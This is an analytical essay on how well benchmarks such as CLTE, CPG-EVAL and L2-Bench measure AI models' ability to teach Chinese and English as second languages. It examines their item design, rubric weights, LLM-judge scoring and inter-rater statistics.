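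The questions fall into five categories: Chinese culture (321), linguistics (307), cross-cultural communication (217), world culture (192) and pedagogy (163). The Chinese culture and world culture categories together have more questions than linguistics and pedagogy combined. Their subtopics include Western art, traditional Chinese medicine and the imperial examination system. This emphasis reflects the importance of culture in the Chinese standards, but a model could answer many of these questions correctly without knowing anything about teaching.

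The second part uses 1,044 questions about 232 passages from the teacher certificate exams. One passage is a dialogue in which a customer chooses a sweater, and one question asks for the best way to explain "sweater" to learners. The right answer is to show them a sweater or a picture of one. The wrong options include translating the word and giving a synonym.

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models, one of them (Qwen3-8B) both with and without its reasoning mode. They also recruited five people with at least a master's degree in teaching Chinese and five non-specialists. The table gives some of the results as percentages. The third column comes from the teaching test.

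| | Basic knowledge | Teacher exam | Teaching practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 86.9 | 76.7 | 69.9 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 71.7 | 60.5 | 69.1 |
| **Qwen3-8B, reasoning** | 65.7 | 57.8 | 67.8 |
| **GPT-4** | 66.6 | 54.9 | 68.1 |
| **Yi-1.5-9B** | 7.3 | 3.8 | 66.9 |
| **Human non-specialists** | 61.3 | 64.1 | 69.1 |
| **Human experts** | 97.6 | 96.5 | 75.0 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher on the first two parts. Most of them were weak in linguistics. GPT-4, for example, got 81% of the pedagogy questions right but only 53% of the linguistics questions. Perhaps the right answer to a pedagogy question is easier to guess from its wording than the right analysis of a Chinese sentence.

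As in the Luxembourgish exams, some scores mainly reflect formatting. The scoring program marks an answer wrong unless the model puts the letter in a particular kind of box, so Yi-1.5-9B's score of 7.3%, far below chance, doesn't measure its knowledge. Qwen3-8B did worse with reasoning than without because it often repeated itself until it ran out of space. With reasoning, it gave a boxed answer to only 80% of the knowledge questions. It got about 82% of those right, compared with 72% for the version without reasoning, although the questions it never finished may have been harder.

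### Teaching a weaker model

The third part of CLTE is meant to measure teaching by its results. It has 120 items from textbooks for Chinese proficiency tests, each with study material, a teaching guideline and a question. In one item, the guideline lists the meanings of the character 儒 (*rú*), which can refer to scholars or to Confucianism, and the student must place four words containing the character in the right sentences.

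A weak older model plays the student and first answers the question with only the study material. The model under test then reads the material and the guideline and writes an explanation, and the student answers again with the explanation in its prompt. The rise in the student's score measures the teaching. Xu and colleagues repeated this with five student models, after training them to answer in the right format.

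This is better than asking models which teaching method is best, because the explanation has to help someone. But the effects were small. The students averaged 65.8% without a teacher and 70.1% with the best one, OpenAI's o1-mini, a gain of about five questions out of 120. Their average scores with the best and worst teachers differed by only about four questions. The averages support Xu and colleagues' claim that scores rose across the board, but in 15 of the 70 pairings of teacher and student, the student did worse after the explanation. Qwen-14B did worse with eight of its 14 teachers, including DeepSeek-R1.

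CLTE's overall score hides how small these effects are because it averages the three parts and uses the student's final score for the third, teaching practice. A teacher that wrote nothing useful would still get about 65.8% on that part. Most of Yi-1.5-9B's overall score of 26% comes from questions that the students could already answer.

It is also unclear how much of the gain is due to teaching. The guideline already contains the point that the question tests, and Xu and colleagues did not try giving it directly to the students. If that helped just as much, the teacher would have added nothing. The students also keep the explanation in front of them while they answer, whereas a human learner would have to remember it. The length of the explanations may matter too, since their average length correlates with the students' scores at about 0.66 across the 14 configurations, although DeepSeek-V3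 did well with short ones.

As a check, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the explanations, and its ratings correlated with the students' scores at about 0.74. This supports the measure somewhat, but GPT-4 may also have preferred longer explanations.

### The comparison with people

The human experts did best on all three parts, and Xu and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1 is better than non-specialists but still behind professionals. The knowledge results support this, but many of the questions come from entrance exams for the degree the experts hold, so the experts belong to a group that such exams had already selected.

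The teaching results are less clear. DeepSeek-R1 scored far higher than the non-specialists on basic knowledge (86.9% against 61.3%), but its explanations helped the students barely more than theirs did (69.9% against 69.1%). Extra knowledge may do little for teaching, or the teaching test may be too insensitive to detect its effect. The human participants wrote explanations for only 30% of the items, and even the experts' advantage is hard to interpret without the students' starting scores on those items.

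### Recognising grammar points

Dong Wang of Waseda University in Tokyo took a narrower approach. Wang (2025), in *CPG-EVAL*, starts from the *Chinese Grammar Learning Manual*, which CTI developed to accompany China's 2021 proficiency standards. It provides 739 usable grammar points, from beginner to advanced, each with nine example sentences. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the examples, and three native speakers checked the results. The benchmark uses them in five tasks:

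- deciding whether one sentence contains a given grammar point
- deciding this for nine sentences at once
- choosing which of five similar points a sentence illustrates
- choosing from all the points in the same category, up to 56 of them
- judging ten sentences, some or all of which merely resemble the point.

One item of the last kind involves identifying which sentences use the particle 过 (*guo*) to express past experience. The sentence meaning "I have read that book" uses it this way, but in the one meaning "He was nearly hit by a car while crossing the road", 过 is a verb meaning "cross".

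The table shows the percentage of correct judgements for the best of the 11 models, the worst, and all 11 on average.

| | Doubao-1.5-pro | InternLM2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One sentence, point present** | 98.2 | 97.0 | 95.1 |
| **One sentence, point absent** | 93.9 | 75.3 | 87.3 |
| **Nine sentences, present in all** | 98.5 | 74.2 | 88.2 |
| **Nine sentences, absent from all** | 94.3 | 31.6 | 73.0 |
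| **Five similar points** | 94.0 | 92.3 | 87.7 |
| **All points in the category** | 92.8 | 54.2 | 76.0 |
| **Ten sentences, half confusing** | 91.9 | 62.4 | 80.3 |
| **Ten sentences, all confusing** | 78.1 | 35.9 | 58.2 |

Judging several sentences at once hardly affected the best model, but InternLM2.5-7B scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. It answered "yes" too often, as most of the models did to some extent. An AI tutor with this bias would tell learners that a sentence illustrates a rule when it does not. Asking about one sentence at a time would reduce the problem for small models.

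Confusing sentences were difficult for every model. Wang concludes from the last two rows that models perform better when there are fewer such sentences, but most of the difference comes from averaging. A model that gets 95% of ordinary matching sentences right and 58% of confusing ones would score about 77% on an even mixture without handling the confusing ones any better, compared with the actual average of 80%.

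The published version, *CPG-EVAL* (2026), adds four human participants, all native speakers with master's degrees in linguistics. As a group, they did better than the models on every task. While checking a sample of 5,935 questions, they and the author found 20 with wrong answers in the key. This error rate is low, but a question with a wrong key can look like one that is too hard for every model.

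Some items that all the models failed are also debatable. Every model said that a sentence meaning "There are only ten participants" contains the adverb 只 (*zhǐ*, "only"), although it uses 仅 (*jǐn*), a different word with the same meaning. This is a mistake under the syllabus, but a tutor who treated the two words as near-synonyms could still explain the sentence well to a learner.

### A narrower name for the construct

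In the April 2025 preprint, Wang described CPG-EVAL as a measure of "pedagogical grammar competence", testing whether models could understand and apply grammar in authentic teaching scenarios. Wang considered pattern recognition, the ability to tell whether a sentence matches a grammar point, too limited to capture that competence, and designed the five tasks to go beyond it.

In the February 2026 journal version, the construct is "pedagogical grammar pattern recognition", a term considered too narrow for the benchmark in the preprint. The five tasks and the total of 43,888 questions are unchanged.

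The new name reflects the difference between matching sentences to grammar points and teaching grammar. A teacher also has to explain the point, think of an example the class will understand, and decide whether a mistake is worth correcting now. The journal version states that the benchmark does not measure "teaching ability" in a broad sense and that it leaves out, among other things, pedagogical decisions and long classroom interaction.

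The narrower claim is much easier to defend. To support a claim about competence, Wang would have needed evidence that models with high scores also explain grammar better, a step Kane calls extrapolation. A claim about recognition needs little extrapolation, because the tasks consist of recognising grammar points. It mostly requires showing that the answer key is right and that the results would hold for other sentences. Construct under-representation also becomes less of a problem, although the test covers no more than before.

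The journal version still makes two broader claims. It calls recognising grammar points an indispensable prerequisite for teaching grammar, but does not test whether models that are bad at recognition teach worse. Its new subtitle presents the study as an evaluation of models' "readiness" as assistants and teammates in language teaching, which involves much more than recognition.

### What a certificate shows about someone who has never taught

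Picking "show a picture" in the sweater question takes some knowledge of teaching. To use that knowledge in a lesson, a model would have to detect that a learner had not understood the word, find or describe a suitable picture, and try something else if the learner now thought the word meant "blue". The exam question supplies the problem and a list of possible solutions. Similarly, a model may correctly answer that teachers should check understanding, then write three paragraphs to a learner without including a question.

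The certificate's designers evidently did not think multiple-choice questions were enough. Under the 2014 syllabus, candidates who pass the 150-question written paper must also pass an interview. In the official *Sample Interview Questions: General Version*, they have three minutes to explain a lesson plan and seven to teach part of it. They also discuss cases, such as a young teacher used to relaxed evening classes who must now prepare university students for an exam. CLTE has no equivalent of the interview.

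Even the interview involves no learners. CTI's *Rules for the International Chinese Teacher Certificate Interview* tell candidates that the examiners will not interact with them and that they must simulate the classroom themselves. For the online version, the *Candidate Instructions for the Intermediate Certificate Interview* have them teach sitting in front of a camera. The 2014 syllabus admitted final-year undergraduates without requiring teaching experience. Because the exam has long certified people who have never taught, a model's lack of classroom experience does not by itself make its result meaningless.

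For those people, though, the exam is only part of the evidence. They have spent many years in classrooms as pupils and have seen what confusion looks like on someone's face. A school can interview them, watch their first lessons and pair them with an experienced colleague. They also keep learning. Peng and Yin's *Enhancing the Professional Learning of International Chinese Language Teachers*, a study of ten university teachers of Chinese, found that the teachers developed through teaching abroad, reflecting on their lessons, and contact with colleagues and students. The 2022 standard likewise treats a newly certified teacher as a novice.

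A model has none of this background, and a company could release it to thousands of learners the day after the exam with no colleague watching. A high score on CLTE's exam questions is reasonable evidence that the model knows much of what a trainee teacher should know, provided that the questions were not in its training data. That is a real risk because Xu and colleagues collected the questions from open sources. A low score is more informative, once formatting errors are ruled out, because a model that often misanalyses Chinese grammar should not explain it to beginners without a teacher checking.

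Developers could measure the gap between knowledge and performance directly. They would ask a model the sweater question, then have it teach the same dialogue to beginners who do not know the word, without telling it what the difficulty is. Repeating this with a few hundred exam questions would show how often a model that knows the right method uses it.

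## L2-Bench: turning teaching frameworks into tasks and scores

On L2-Bench, a model has to write lesson plans, feedback or tests, rather than choose between ready-made teaching methods as it does in CLTE's exam questions. Oxford University Press (OUP), which publishes English courses and tests, started the project in 2025 and worked with researchers from the University of Oxford. The benchmark consists of 1,000 requests that teachers, learners and others might send to a chatbot, each with a rubric for scoring the reply. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) described the method and a pilot study in March. The *L2-Bench* paper reported results for nine models in July, and the team released the tasks and rubrics a week later.

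### Choosing a construct

Models already scored close to the maximum on tests of teaching knowledge, so Edgell and colleagues wanted tasks that required models to apply that knowledge. They first looked at benchmarks in medicine, which had moved from factual questions towards realistic cases. They then compared professional frameworks for language teachers, looking for work that several frameworks described and that a model could not do by recalling a textbook.

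The project's papers list the source frameworks differently:

| Framework | Pilot paper | Results paper, main text | Results paper, appendix list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eaquals Framework** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **British Council framework for teachers' professional development** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **CEFR** | Yes | Yes | Only as "CEFR-aligned frameworks" |
| **Cambridge English Teaching Framework** | No | Yes | Yes |
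| **Millin's framework for writers of teaching materials** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **European Profiling Grid** | No | No | Yes |

In *How can we decide whether an AI tool or system is effective*, Knight (2026) also names the Oxford Principles of Language Learning, a summary of research findings. The disagreement about the CEFR matters because the CEFR describes learners, whereas the European Profiling Grid describes teachers. Neither paper matches individual descriptors to the competencies based on them, so outsiders can't easily check how much of each framework the benchmark kept. The CEFR's clearest role in the finished benchmark is to supply the learners' levels.

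The team called its construct "second language learning experience design". It covers the work of classroom teachers and people who write materials and tests, plan courses or train teachers. The *L2-Bench* paper explicitly excludes the question of whether learners learn more, which is a sensible limit for a benchmark of written replies. Knight and Edgell (2026) announced the results under a less careful title, *Which LLM do you think is best for language learning?*, a question that nobody can answer without evidence from learners.

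### Twelve competencies

The taxonomy has 12 competencies, which the team divided into 31 sub-competencies. The last column shows the number of criteria that tasks with the same sub-competency share.

| Competency | Sub-competencies | Shared criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Create a course plan | 3 | 9 |
| Plan a lesson | 2 | 12 |
| Plan an activity | 6 | 9 |
| Manage activities in class | 2 | 2 |
| Present language points | 1 | 8 |
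| Act as a conversation partner | 2 | 5 |
| Evaluate a student's performance | 1 | 3 |
| Give feedback | 5 | 6 |
| Track progress | 2 | 3 |
| Manage social and emotional aspects | 2 | 7 |
| Create assessments | 3 | 6 |
| Support teachers' professional development | 2 | 2 |

The team wrote trial tasks while it was still drafting this list, and revised the sub-competencies when the tasks exposed gaps or vague wording.

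L2-Bench adapts frameworks for human teachers to software. It adds holding a conversation as a competency, which the frameworks don't list because human teachers can do it without training. It drops Eaquals's three phases of development and statements of values and attitudes, and turns the Eaquals area on the teacher as professional into the ability to advise another teacher.

Other changes leave gaps. Managing activities in class has only two shared criteria: whether instructions are clear and learners have understood them, and whether learners are grouped sensibly. Eaquals also expects teachers to adjust the pace to learners' reactions and respond to their needs as they arise. This part of the construct is under-represented because a written reply can only describe such behaviour, not demonstrate it.

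### From an Eaquals descriptor to a feedback criterion

Feedback is an example of how a descriptor becomes a score. Eaquals expects teachers in the first phase to give clear feedback that "identifies positive points as well as areas which need further work". The closest match in L2-Bench is a sub-competency about commenting on the positive aspects of a learner's performance. The team added it after the pilot. The pilot paper gives the total as 31 sub-competencies but lists only 30, and this one is not on the list.

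The new sub-competency has a single criterion, worth 6 points, which a reply meets if it comments on at least one positive aspect of the learner's performance. The other shared criteria for feedback are:

- estimating the likely cause of an error (5 points)
- commenting only on the areas that matter most for this learner and learning goal (5)
- explaining that choice where it helps (4)
- giving explanations, models or hints that the learner can use (8)
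- suggesting or providing activities for improvement (7).

These criteria are much easier to apply than the original descriptor. Two raters might disagree about whether feedback "identifies positive points" well enough, but they can usually agree on whether it contains any praise. The criteria also cover things that the Eaquals feedback descriptors do not spell out, such as diagnosing the cause of an error.

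The conversion also lost several things. The shared criteria no longer require feedback to be clear, or include the second-phase skill of helping learners to see their own progress. Nothing requires the praise to be specific, so a reply might earn the 6 points by calling the learner's choice of topic interesting.

The most serious gap is accuracy. The sub-competency mentions identifying errors, but its only criterion concerns their causes. If a learner writes "I have lived here since five years", a model could wrongly change "have lived" to "live", leave "since" alone, and still pass two of the six criteria by offering a plausible cause and some praise. The judge could catch the mistake only through a task-specific criterion or by deciding that the learner could not use the explanation to improve.

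### What the pilot study found

Before producing the full set of tasks, the researchers had 39 master's students at the University of Birmingham rate 325 of them. Only eight of the students had teaching experience, though 32 were international students who used English as an L2. They worked in eight teams and gave 1,128 pairs of ratings, scoring from 1 to 5 how realistic each task was and how well its rubric could distinguish good replies from poor ones. The tasks averaged 4.24 and the rubrics 3.93. The lowest-rated rubrics were those for presenting language points (3.69) and giving feedback (3.77).

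The students hardly agreed about the rubrics. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.01 overall and no higher than 0.10 for any competency. These values are low partly because most ratings were 4 or 5, and even small disagreements lower alpha sharply when ratings vary so little.

Edgell and colleagues treated a different statistic, a Cronbach's alpha of 0.95, as an early sign that the construct was sound. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently scores on different items rise and fall together. Here the scores were students' opinions of rubrics, so a high value mainly means that some students rated more generously than others across many tasks. It doesn't support the researchers' conclusion, because it provides no evidence that a model that does well on one feedback task will do well on another.

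The alpha of 0.95 is also less impressive than it looks. About 250 tasks had the three ratings that the analysis required, and with that many tasks, an average correlation of only about 0.07 between them would produce an alpha that high. The researchers also filled in missing ratings with averages, which they acknowledge may have raised alpha.

The students' written reports were probably more useful than the statistics. In them, the students pointed out oversimplified sub-competencies and criteria whose importance depended on the setting. In response, the team developed a systematic way of describing context and expanded the criteria that apply to all tasks from five to nine. In the final version, a model also earns points for recognising that a request lacks necessary information and stating its assumptions, which a good teacher trainer would value. A model that always produces a confident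 lesson plan would not earn those points.

The final benchmark may be weaker than the pilot on offensive content. The pilot rubrics deducted 10 points for offensive content and 5 for content that a teacher would need to handle sensitively. The final universal criteria penalise cultural insensitivity and breaches of privacy, but none of them mentions offensive content in general.

### Writing 1,000 tasks

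The final version uses 33 context factors to describe a task's setting, in five groups: the learners, their purpose, the learning context, the teacher and the available resources. Class size, for example, has five possible values, from two or three learners to more than 30. Other factors include whether the learners' first language uses the Latin script and whether the class has internet access. Unusual combinations of factors make it less likely that the same task appears in a model's training data. Because real requests are often vague, the team specified the context fully in only 56% of tasks, giving partial details in 33% and very few in the remaining 11%.

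Experts wrote the first examples and the instructions for generating more. AI models then drafted tasks, criteria and reference answers, which are examples of strong replies. Experts revised the drafts, sometimes having the models generate them again, and a different expert approved the results. The team worked in batches of up to 144 tasks, 12 per competency, so it could improve the instructions between batches. It settled the shared criteria before drafting task-specific ones because graders tend to change their criteria while grading.

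The drafting models were versions of Anthropic's Claude. A Claude model also marks the replies, with access to the reference answer, and a Claude model scored highest. Experts' revisions reduce the risk that the reference answers favour Claude's habits, such as a particular way of laying out a lesson. They may not remove it, since editors tend to leave acceptable text alone. The team could check by having another company's model draft a batch of tasks and seeing whether the ranking changed.

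The tasks are spread fairly evenly across competencies, with about 80 to 110 for each, according to *How capable is AI in language education?* (Edgell, Pattis and Knight, 2026). But 71% are written as if from teachers and only 9% as if from learners, so the overall score mainly measures how well a model helps teachers. A separate score for the learner tasks would be more useful to a company building an app for learners.

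### How a reply becomes a score

Each rubric combines three kinds of criteria. Task-specific criteria, such as using the text a teacher supplied, apply to a single task. Consensus criteria, the shared criteria counted above, belong to a sub-competency. Universal criteria apply across the benchmark and cover factors such as the learners' age, CEFR level and available resources. Their weights depend on the context. For example, suiting the learners' age is worth 10 points for primary pupils but only 2 for adults.

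Weights range from −10 to +10. The team's guidelines reserve +10 for essential features, +5 for important but not central ones and +2 for nice-to-have ones. Negative weights are for things a reply should avoid. The team chose the weights by judgement, whereas the difficulty values of the original CEFR descriptors came from a statistical analysis of teachers' ratings.

The LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, considers one criterion at a time. It receives the request, the reference answer and the model's reply, and answers only "true" or "false". The score for the task is then:

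score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

The *L2-Bench* paper gives the example of a learner who reads, writes and understands English well but panics when speaking in front of other people, and asks why. Its rubric is:

| Criterion | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why speaking anxiety occurs | Task-specific | +8 |
| Provides strategies to manage it | Task-specific | +7 |
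| Shows understanding and empathy | Consensus | +7 |
| Raises awareness of self-efficacy | Consensus | +5 |
| Develops self-regulated learning | Consensus | +4 |
| Uses language appropriate for the CEFR level | Universal | +9 |
| Is inappropriate for cultural sensitivities | Universal | −10 |

The positive weights add up to 40. A reply that meets every positive criterion except the one about self-regulated learning scores 36/40, or 90%. If it also breaches the cultural criterion, perhaps by telling the learner to practise over a drink in a bar when their religion forbids alcohol, it scores 26/40, or 65%.

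Under this formula, good features can make up for bad ones. A reply that meets all the positive criteria but is culturally inappropriate scores 75%. One that explains the anxiety well and offers good strategies, but shows no empathy and doesn't mention self-efficacy, scores 70%. Many teachers would rank the second reply higher. Messick's structural aspect of validity concerns the match between the scoring rule and the construct. The formula would fail on this aspect if some mistakes make a reply unusable whatever else it contains.

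The largest positive weight, 9 points, is for language at the right CEFR level, but the request doesn't state a level. The judge has to infer one from the learner's message and then decide whether the reply suits it.

The rubric also favours longer replies, because a reply with more content has more chances to meet the six positive criteria. An anxious learner might prefer three kind sentences and a question, but a reply that short would be unlikely to meet all six.

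The published examples do not quite follow the paper's rules. Under these rules, all nine universal criteria apply to every task, but the anxiety example includes only two and the lesson-planning example only three. The lesson-planning rubric has no negative criteria, so a culturally inappropriate plan would lose points only if it also failed a positive one. It also gives 10 points for suiting the learning context, which is the weight for a fully specified context, although the paper classifies this context as partially specified. The examples may be abridged, but anyone using the benchmark should check the released rubrics.

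### Results for nine models

Each model answered every task three times. The table gives the average scores as percentages. The last column adjusts for length, so longer replies earn less credit.

| Model | All 1,000 tasks | 267 hard tasks | Length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 85.5 | 73.4 | 84.0 |
| **GPT 5.4** | 84.1 | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 83.4 | 69.9 | 83.7 |
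| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 80.7 | 68.5 | 81.7 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 80.2 | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 79.1 | 66.6 | 80.1 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 78.8 | 65.4 | 77.1 |
| **Qwen3 32B** | 65.8 | 53.3 | 66.3 |
| **Magistral Small** | 50.7 | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The benchmark clearly separates the two weakest models from the rest, but differences near the top are less certain. The 95% confidence intervals for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlap, and the models ranked second to fourth change order when scores are adjusted for length. The intervals also account only for random variation in task selection, not for judge errors or flaws in the criteria. The *L2-Bench* paper acknowledges that such errors could be as large as the gaps between the top three models.

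A buyer may care more about price. Knight and Edgell report that the best model can cost roughly 100 times as much as cheaper models in the test, and that six other models scored within seven points of it.

The paper defines the hard tasks as those on which the top three models all scored below 80%, so these models' averages on them had to be below 80%. It nevertheless presents their scores of 69.9% to 73.4% as a notable drop. The other six models provide better evidence because their scores weren't used to select the tasks. Their scores dropped by 11 to 13 points, which suggests that something about these tasks makes it harder for models in general to score well. The cause could be the teaching problem or an unusually strict rubric. Teachers could find out which by reading the failed criteria on a sample of the 267 tasks and judging whether the replies deserved to fail.

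### Strong on plans, weaker in conversation

All the models did relatively well at planning lessons and activities, which the paper calls structured tasks, and less well at conversation, giving feedback and evaluating students' performance, which it calls open-ended. Many teachers find the same when they use chatbots. However, competency accounts for only about 9% of the variation in Claude Opus 4.7's task scores and 19% in Magistral Small's. Most of the variation is between tasks within the same competency, so a model's average for "giving feedback" is a poor predictor of how good its feedback on a particular piece of writing will be.

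The pattern may also come partly from the rubrics. A lesson plan can earn points by including stages, timings and instructions, which models do readily, but feedback has to be selective. If experienced teachers answered the same tasks and also scored lower on feedback than on lesson plans, stricter feedback rubrics would be a likely explanation, but the team has not published scores for teachers working without AI.

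The conversation scores need checking before anyone interprets them. One consensus criterion gives 8 points for responding in real time, which the judge cannot assess from a written reply. Another has a weight of −7 and reads "Does not include teacher explanations or rationales for its response". The judge answers "true" when a reply meets a criterion, so a model that properly stays in the conversation would lose 7 points, while one that stopped to explain its teaching would not. On a rubric with 40 positive points, this penalty would reduce a perfect reply's score to 82.5%.

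This may be only a slip in the paper, but if it affected the scoring, even the ranking of models as conversation partners is unreliable. GPT 5.4, second overall, did worse in conversation than Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, possibly because it stayed in its role more consistently. The single-turn format is another limit, because no model had to keep a conversation going or recover from a misunderstanding.

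The results for different types of user show why the overall score is only a rough guide. On tasks from learners, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 81.5% and GPT 5.4 78.2%. There are only about 90 such tasks, so each score has a margin of error of roughly two points. The difference between Gemini and Claude could easily be due to chance, but GPT 5.4's lower score is harder to explain that way.

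### Newer models

Newer versions have superseded at least three of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which came first, second and fourth. The translation company LILT lists results for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash on its *Multilingual Evaluation Surface* page.

As of 24 November 2026, the *L2-Bench* home page still listed a leaderboard as coming "shortly", and the Oxford University Press blog had no results after July. The July scores are best treated as a record of the nine models tested, because a newer version could be better at planning lessons but no better at giving feedback.

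The team has also released its scoring program, so anyone can now run a newer model on the tasks. But the rubrics and reference answers are public too, and a model trained on them could score higher without being better at the work. The team included a marker string that lets developers filter the dataset out of their training data, and withheld a similar set of tasks to check later whether models have memorised the public ones.

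## L2-Bench: what its validation evidence shows

Before publishing its leaderboard, the L2-Bench team asked teachers and other specialists to check the tasks and rubrics in a study that ran from 2 to 12 March 2026. *L2-Bench* reports the results, including several that missed the team's own targets. The results are good evidence that the tasks are realistic, but much weaker evidence of what the scores mean.

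### The practitioner study

The team invited 367 practitioners, of whom 241 took part. It excluded 20 whose behaviour suggested carelessness or cheating, such as spending less than a minute on a typical task. Of the remaining 221, about 86% had at least ten years' experience in education, nearly two-thirds were classroom teachers, and 35 worked for Oxford University Press.

Practitioners rated each task from 1 to 5 for authenticity and for the adequacy of its criteria. They then chose between two unlabelled answers to the task, the benchmark's reference answer and a reply from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 145 practitioners who had more time also marked one of the answers pass or fail on each criterion in the rubric.

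The practitioners gave 1,447 ratings of 474 tasks, so each person rated six or seven tasks and each task received about three ratings. Edgell and colleagues had planned a much larger study, with about 710 practitioners and five ratings for each of 1,300 tasks. They had also set targets:

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Task authenticity** | Above 4.0 | 4.42 |
| **Criteria adequacy** | Above 3.5 | 4.18 |
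| **Cronbach's alpha** | Above 0.70 | 0.53 (authenticity), 0.61 (criteria) |
| **Preference for reference answers** | About 70% | 51.3% |
| **Judge's kappa with practitioners** | Above 0.60 | 0.719 or 0.746 |

The ratings for authenticity and criteria met their targets in all 12 competencies. Loyalty to the publisher does not seem to have inflated them, since Oxford University Press staff gave lower authenticity ratings (4.28) than practitioners from outside networks (4.52). The ratings are good evidence for part of what Messick called the content aspect of validity, because experienced people recognised the tasks as relevant to their work and mostly thought the rubrics covered what mattered.

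The ratings provide less evidence about whether the tasks represent the whole job. A teacher who sees six or seven requests can judge whether each is realistic, but cannot easily tell what the other 994 leave out. The team also describes the list of 12 competencies as validated, but the practitioners rated individual tasks and rubrics, not the list.

The team goes further and calls the high ratings "strong evidence that the construct is coherent at the sub-competency level", but, as in the pilot, favourable opinions of the tasks are no evidence that a model that does well on one will do well on another. If driving instructors and chefs rated a set of driving and cookery tasks as highly realistic, that would not show that driving and cooking were one ability.

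To check its leaderboard, the team ranked the nine models again on 504 "validated" tasks, which it says practitioners had reviewed and confirmed, and the order stayed the same. But 504 is the number of tasks selected for the study. The final data include ratings for only 474 of them, and about 40% of tasks did not reach the target of three ratings.

### Rater severity and the leftover variation

Some practitioners are stricter than others, and the team used a statistical model to measure how much this affected the ratings:

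rating = overall average + practitioner's severity + remainder

Severity accounted for about a third of the variance in criteria adequacy (0.163, with 0.340 remaining) and 27% of the variance in authenticity. The team concludes from the other 67% to 73% that practitioners "track a shared underlying quality signal" while using the rating scale differently.

However, the remainder contains everything except severity. Real differences in quality between rubrics go into it, and so do misreadings, tiredness and personal taste. Two invented cases fit the team's result for criteria adequacy equally well:

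| | Severity | Differences between rubrics | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case A** | 0.163 | 0.300 | 0.040 |
| **Case B** | 0.163 | 0.000 | 0.340 |

The model gives the same output whether practitioners largely agree about which rubrics are better, after adjusting for how severely each one rates, or do not agree at all. It therefore cannot show that they agree.

Edgell and colleagues originally planned a model with a separate term for each task, which would have distinguished the two cases, but the July model omits that term. The team says that having so few ratings per task, about three, made some of its planned methods impractical, and the estimate would certainly be rough. Fitting the original model to the existing ratings would still be more informative than the current result. Until the team does this, it has little basis for its claim that practitioners agreed strongly about the relative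 ranking of items.

The team also relies on Cronbach's alpha, which it describes as showing moderate coherence. By the scale in its own appendix, 0.53 is "poor" and 0.61 "questionable". A more basic problem is that the statistic may be measuring severity again, as it mainly did in the pilot. Suppose three practitioners rate three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Practitioner A** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
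| **Practitioner B** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Practitioner C** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Cronbach's alpha is a perfect 1 if the calculation treats the tasks as questionnaire items, as the pilot's did. But no two practitioners agree on any rating, and each of the three thinks all the tasks are equally good.

The team argues that constant differences in the practitioners' severity do not affect Cronbach's alpha. That is true only if the calculation treats the practitioners as the items. If it does, the alphas of 0.53 and 0.61 would be modest evidence that the practitioners agree about which tasks are better. But the practitioners supplied only about 1.4% of the ratings they would have given if everyone had rated every task, so the result depends heavily on how the team handled the missing ratings, which the paper does not explain.

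### Agreement on passes and failures

When practitioners marked answers against the rubrics, their verdicts matched 89.8% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.362. Most verdicts were passes, so practitioners would often have agreed by chance.

The agreement on failures is easier to picture as a probability. If one practitioner has failed a criterion, the chance that another also fails it is roughly:

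alpha + (1 − alpha) × overall failure rate

If 89.8% is the agreement between pairs of practitioners, the two published figures imply a failure rate of about 9%. The chance that a second practitioner would also fail a criterion the first had failed is then 0.362 + 0.638 × 0.09, or about 42%. Practitioners failed the reference answers on 19% of criteria, and at that rate the chance would be about 48%. In both cases, the second practitioner would be slightly more likely to pass the criterion than to fail it. This matters for the leaderboard because good models meet most criteria, so their ranking depends largely on the ones they fail.

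The team designed the reference answers to earn the highest possible score, but practitioners passed them on only 80.9% of criteria. The team attributes this to real ambiguity in teaching. Some reference answers may also be flawed, and some criteria may require things that a sensible answer would leave out.

Confusing wording could also explain part of the shortfall. One of the negative criteria reads "The response is not appropriate for the available resources". A good answer should fail it, but a practitioner who saw nothing wrong might well choose "pass". When the team ran candidate AI judges repeatedly, it found 101 cases in which a judge changed its verdict, and attributed 11 of them to confusion over negatives. Separate pass rates for positive and negative criteria would show how much of the shortfall comes from the wording.

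### The blind comparison

Practitioners preferred the reference answer to Claude Sonnet 4.6's reply in 51.3% of 1,402 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 54%, well below the 70% target. The reference answers had a clear advantage only on tasks about learners' emotions, where practitioners chose them 64% of the time.

Knight and Edgell tell the public that the top models reach "human-level responses on many tasks". The comparison does not test this, because Claude models drafted the reference answers and experts then revised them. An even split shows that practitioners had no overall preference between a Claude model's reply and an edited answer that also began as a Claude draft. Practitioners also could not rate the two as equally good, so anyone who saw no difference had to guess, which would push the result towards 50%.

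The result also raises a question about the scoring, because the judge uses the reference answer as a guide to quality. If practitioners do not generally prefer the reference answer to an ordinary model reply, a reply that differs from the reference is not necessarily worse.

The team may already have the data for a more useful test, which is to compare the rubric scores for each pair of answers with the practitioners' choice. If practitioners usually chose the higher-scoring answer, that would be evidence that the rubrics capture something practitioners value. If they chose it only half the time, the team would have to explain what the scores measure.

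### Complexity or noise

The team argues that disagreement can be informative, and sees the low agreement as a sign that the construct is complex. Deciding whether feedback correctly diagnoses a learner's error takes a lot of inference, and practitioners bring different teaching philosophies to it. The team cites Messick to support the view that validity does not depend on perfect consensus.

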